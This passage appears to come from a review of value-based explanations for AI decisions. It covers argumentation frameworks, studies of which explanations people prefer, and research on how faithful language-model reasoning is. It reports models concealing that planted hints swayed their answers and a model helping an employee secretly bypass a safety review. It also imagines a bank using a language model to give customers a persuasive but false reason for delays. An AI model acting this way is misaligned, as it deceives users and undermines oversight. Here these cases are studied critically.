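Warning scores 1 lower than charging on readiness, 2 higher on preventing harm, 1 lower on autonomy and the same on everything else. Clause 7 requires the better action to score at least 1 higher on preventing harm, at most 1 lower on commitments, at most 2 lower on doing good, and no lower on preventing immobility. Warning meets all of these conditions, so it is preferable to charging.

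Liao and colleagues turn the comparisons into arguments in three steps:

1. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument of the form "these consequences are acceptable, so do this". Charging, warning, notifying and looking for a task qualify, while reminding and engaging do not.
2. Each preference between two of these actions gives an argument that the consequences of the worse one are not acceptable. There are six of these, so the framework has ten arguments.
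3. An argument attacks every argument that assumes what it denies. For example, the argument that warning is preferable to notifying attacks the argument for notifying, and also attacks the arguments that use notifying to reject something else.

Nothing attacks the argument for warning, because no clause ranks another action above it. The only preferred extension contains this argument and the three arguments for preferring warning to charging, notifying and looking for a task. The robot therefore warns the patient.

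The explanation comes from the same structure. The robot warns because preventing harm outweighs doing less good and intruding on the patient's autonomy. It doesn't charge, because warning is preferable under clause 7. This explanation leaves out doing good because both actions score −1 on it. The robot doesn't notify the overseer yet, because that would prevent no more harm than a warning and would intrude more on the patient's autonomy.

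The method can also explain what the robot believes. In the example, its sensors report both a low battery and a full one. Another report, that the battery is behaving abnormally, undermines the argument that the battery is full, so the robot concludes that it is low. Charging now scores 2 on readiness, but warning is still the preferred action.

It wins because clause 7 sets no effective limit on losses of readiness. The clause sets no effective limit on losses of autonomy either, so a gain of 1 in preventing harm can justify any intrusion that the scores can express. A family might object to that policy, which they could find only because the principle is written down.

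The scores are harder to question. The decision tree learned them from examples supplied by a project ethicist, but the explanation doesn't show why charging the battery counts as harming the patient by 1. Liao and colleagues leave it to future work to connect each clause to the cases behind it. The robot could then cite the verdicts that led to clause 7, and a critic could ask whether those cases resemble this one. Similarly, the bank's table doesn't show who decided that a day-old account threatens the customer's savings.

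### Inferring the values behind an act

People outside the bank can't look up the agent's ordering. They see only that the payment is late, and have to work out which values and beliefs would explain it. This is abductive reasoning, which means reasoning from an outcome to its best explanation. *Representing Abductive Practical Reasoning as an Action-Based Alternating Transition System* (Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) allows for this by reversing the scheme for choosing an action. The reversed scheme explains the current circumstances S by supposing that someone did action A in earlier circumstances R with motive M.

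A program can find these explanations in a transition system with values. It searches for a state and a joint action that lead to the present state, where the transition promotes a motive of at least one participating agent. Fifteen critical questions then test the result. Five concern the choice between explanations, such as whether another motive would explain the same action or would have deterred the agent from it. The other ten concern the model, such as whether the action was possible at all.

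*Did he jump or was he pushed?* (Bex, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) applies the scheme to a death. Ishmael is standing on a narrow bridge above a river, next to a tramline, and Ahab is running towards him. As Ahab reaches him, Ishmael falls into the river. He may have jumped, or Ahab may have pushed him. A push could also have left him safely on the bridge, so the model includes "nature" as a third agent that determines where he lands.

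Four motives are possible. Progress means a clear path for Ahab, and safety means Ishmael's safety. The others are Ahab's revenge and oblivion, which Ishmael may want for himself. What happened depends on which motive each man ranked first:

| Person | Motive ranked first | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ahab | Revenge | Murder |
| Ahab | Progress | Arguably manslaughter |
| Ahab | Oblivion for Ishmael | A mercy killing |
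| Ahab | Safety | He did not push |
| Ishmael | Oblivion | Suicide |
| Ishmael | Progress | He jumped to let Ahab pass |
| Ishmael | Safety | He did not jump |

Five of these seven orderings would explain the same fall. Bex and colleagues choose between them by assuming that people normally put safety first and requiring evidence for any other ordering. Such evidence might come from witnesses who heard Ishmael say that life was not worth living, or heard Ahab threaten him. A motive alone is not enough, because many people have a reason for revenge and very few kill for it. The explanation also has to show why this person acted on the motive.

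If both men put safety first, the only remaining explanation is that Ahab was pushing Ishmael out of the way of a tram and the push went wrong. This explanation holds even if there was no tram, as long as Ahab believed one was coming. An observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs can therefore attribute the wrong values to it.

Even a settled explanation of a choice leaves much of the agent's ordering of values unknown. If Ahab acted from revenge, revenge came first, but his other three motives could be in any of six orders. An observer learns just as little from the late payment, because the bank may rank security above promptness or may want to earn interest on the money while it waits.

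### Which explanations people prefer

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, draws on Bertram Malle's research into how people explain their own behaviour. Malle found that people give three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and "valuings" such as "I like snow", which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. The paper represents valuings in software as preferences between options, so they are more specific than values such as safety.

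One example is Jo, an academic who wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, offers good free coffee in her office if she is there. The shop sells very good coffee. Jo cares most about quality.

The program represents the options as a tree of goals and actions. When somebody asks about an action, the program goes through the choices that led to it. For each choice, it reports the condition that made the selected option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the preference that decided between any that remained. If Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop for coffee, the explanation is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. The belief about Ann explains why Jo didn't go to Ann's office, and the preference explains why Jo didn't go to the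 kitchen. The explanation can also include the goal, steps that prepare for later ones, and earlier attempts that failed.

In a first test, 109 people recruited online each saw one of three versions of Jo's behaviour and ranked five explanations of it. They preferred the explanation that combined a valuing with beliefs and the one that gave a specific comparison, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Two of the three groups ranked the combination above the comparison. A vague valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available", came last except in the group where Jo went to the shop, where it was a good explanation.

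In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) ran a second test with a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket. Explanations for the purchase could include beliefs (no bicycle was available), a valuing (the bus is quickest, which matters most to the user), a desire (to let the user catch the bus) and a link (the user needs a ticket to travel). Participants rated and ranked five explanations that combined these reasons in different ways.

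| Element in the explanation | Effect on the odds that people prefer it |
|---|---|
| Valuing | About 11 times higher |
| Belief | About 2.3 times higher |
| Desire | About 1.7 times higher |
| Link | About 69% lower |

The most popular explanation contained only beliefs and a valuing. It is unclear whether people disliked links, because only the longest explanation had one and they may have disliked its length instead. They did not simply want short explanations, though, since the most popular one was longer than those that gave only the valuing or only the beliefs.

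Both tests measured which explanations people liked. Nobody had to predict what the assistant would do next or spot a mistake in its reasoning, so the tests don't show which explanations helped. Winikoff and Sidorenko also found a moderate correlation of 0.46, among 74 people, between trust in the assistant and trust in technology generally. They find this encouraging because a correlation that is only moderate leaves room for explanations to affect trust. However, every participant saw explanations, so the test can't show whether explanations raised trust.

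### Justifications and causes

A justification shows that good reasons support an action, while a causal explanation identifies what produced it. If the bank's agent had held the payment because of a coin toss, the argument from security would still justify holding it but would have played no part in the decision. People's justifications can also differ from the causes of their actions, as when the doctor's defence in court left out some of his reasons for acting.

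A value-based explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the agent decided, if the agent used the arguments and ordering it cites to decide. The eldercare robot instead decides by sorting its actions, and the arguments come from a separate model of that process. But the model uses the robot's own scores and principle, and Liao and colleagues prove that the model accepts exactly the actions the robot could choose, so the explanation still identifies the right scores and clauses.

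Language models have no such guarantee. They can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the answer may have other causes. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 models with downloadable weights ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

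*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model can go on reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, so some of its reasoning comes too late to affect that answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. This is reassuring for long calculations, but less so for choices between values, which a model can often make without working anything out.

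*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers generally help other models predict what it will do in similar cases. Only about 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor into a wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small models. But the explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they scored 6.0% on a measure of improved prediction, against 42.8% for questions about diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to act and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which misled all the predictors.

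In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for causes by experiment. Their program finds an odd response, edits the prompt, and measures how often the response recurs. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two quantities "max" and "min", although the one called "max" did not set the maximum. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review. The investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", an effect that would have been hard to predict by reading those words as a list of values.

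Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model knows more about itself than another model can learn. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. At least for these models, a model's explanation of its own behaviour deserves no more trust than an explanation from another model trained on the same data.

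Another way to check stated values is to compare them with the advice a model gives. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of Schwartz's ten values they would encourage in a given situation, then had them advise the person in it. A score of 1 means that the advice matched the stated values perfectly:

| Model | Advice given at once | Advice after written reasoning | Random labels |
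|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The match was worse in three of the four models when they reasoned first. These models are small or old, and another language model judged which values the advice expressed. Its judgments agreed well but not perfectly with people's. Rakshit and colleagues also count it as suppression when GPT-4o raises a value in its reasoning but leaves it out of its advice. A good reasoner should sometimes do this, because a relevant value can be outweighed. A value-based explanation would include the outweighed value as an objection, so a reader could tell whether the model had considered it before leaving it out of the advice.

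### Letting a language model supply the arguments

One response to unfaithful reasoning is to have a language model write the arguments and an ordinary program draw the conclusion. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents an interactive system of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. Users can inspect and change the arguments behind a decision, and the system then revises its assessment.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends the idea to choices with many options. Its system, ArgEval, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and writes arguments for and against each one. It gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and a condition, such as a limit on the patient's general fitness. For each patient, the system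 removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and calculates a score from the rest.

The calculation first combines the objections. If their strengths are v₁, v₂ and so on, their joint strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

and the supporting arguments combine in the same way. If support exceeds attack, the treatment's score rises from its starting point s to s + (1 − s) × (support − attack). If attack exceeds support, the score falls to s − s × (attack − support). Suppose a treatment starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and objections of 0.5 and 0.4. The objections combine to 0.7, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A doctor who thinks the weaker objection deserves 0.8 can change it. The objections then combine to 0.9 and the score falls to 0.45.

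Dejl and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, comparing its results with rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched the rules in 88.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% when the same language model scored the treatments directly, and it generated about a quarter as much text as direct scoring. With a second language model, though, the best version matched in 84.9% of cases and direct scoring in 87.8%. Results across all versions ranged from 44.3% to 88.2%, so small design choices had a large effect.

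The match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 counts as correct for a recommended treatment, 0.25 to 0.75 for a possible one, and 0 to 0.5 for one that is not recommended. If the boundaries count, a score of exactly 0.5 is correct for all three. In the best version, every treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no argument applies, so some matches may reflect a lack of arguments. This version also scored higher than direct scoring, 0.977 against 0.953, on a separate measure of whether it ranked suitable treatments first.

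A fixed formula computes the score from the arguments, so the arguments explain the score faithfully. They do not explain why the language model gave one objection a strength of 0.4, and that number is as opaque as any other output of the model. But a doctor can see the number and correct it, and the correction, right or wrong, carries over to every later patient to whom the argument applies. In one test, corrections prompted by a single case substantially improved the results for the others.

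### How much to show, and how far to believe it

A faithful explanation can still be too long to use. The eldercare robot needs ten arguments for one simple decision, six of which compare pairs of actions. With 20 eligible actions, there would be 190 pairs. Dejl and colleagues limited ArgEval to arguments and replies to those arguments, partly to avoid overloading its users. A contrastive question, which asks why the robot chose one action rather than another, helps more because the answer only has to compare that pair. The full framework should still be available, because whoever chooses which part to show can leave out an embarrassing objection.

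A short, appealing reason can be more dangerous than a long one. Liao and colleagues cite a study of expert systems in which justifications changed users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation did. They offer this as a reason to provide justifications, but it is equally a reason for caution, because a justification can persuade people without describing what caused the choice. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training makes this likely in language models, since it rewards them for reasons that people find good, safe and satisfying. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

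Suppose the bank holds payments to earn interest, but has a language model write to customers that it delayed their payments because it puts the safety of their savings above speed. This explanation combines a belief with a valuing, the form people preferred in both tests, and many customers would probably be grateful for it. But it implies that the bank would pay promptly if there were no sign of fraud. An auditor can test this by submitting the same payment to an account the customer has used for years and seeing whether the bank still holds it.
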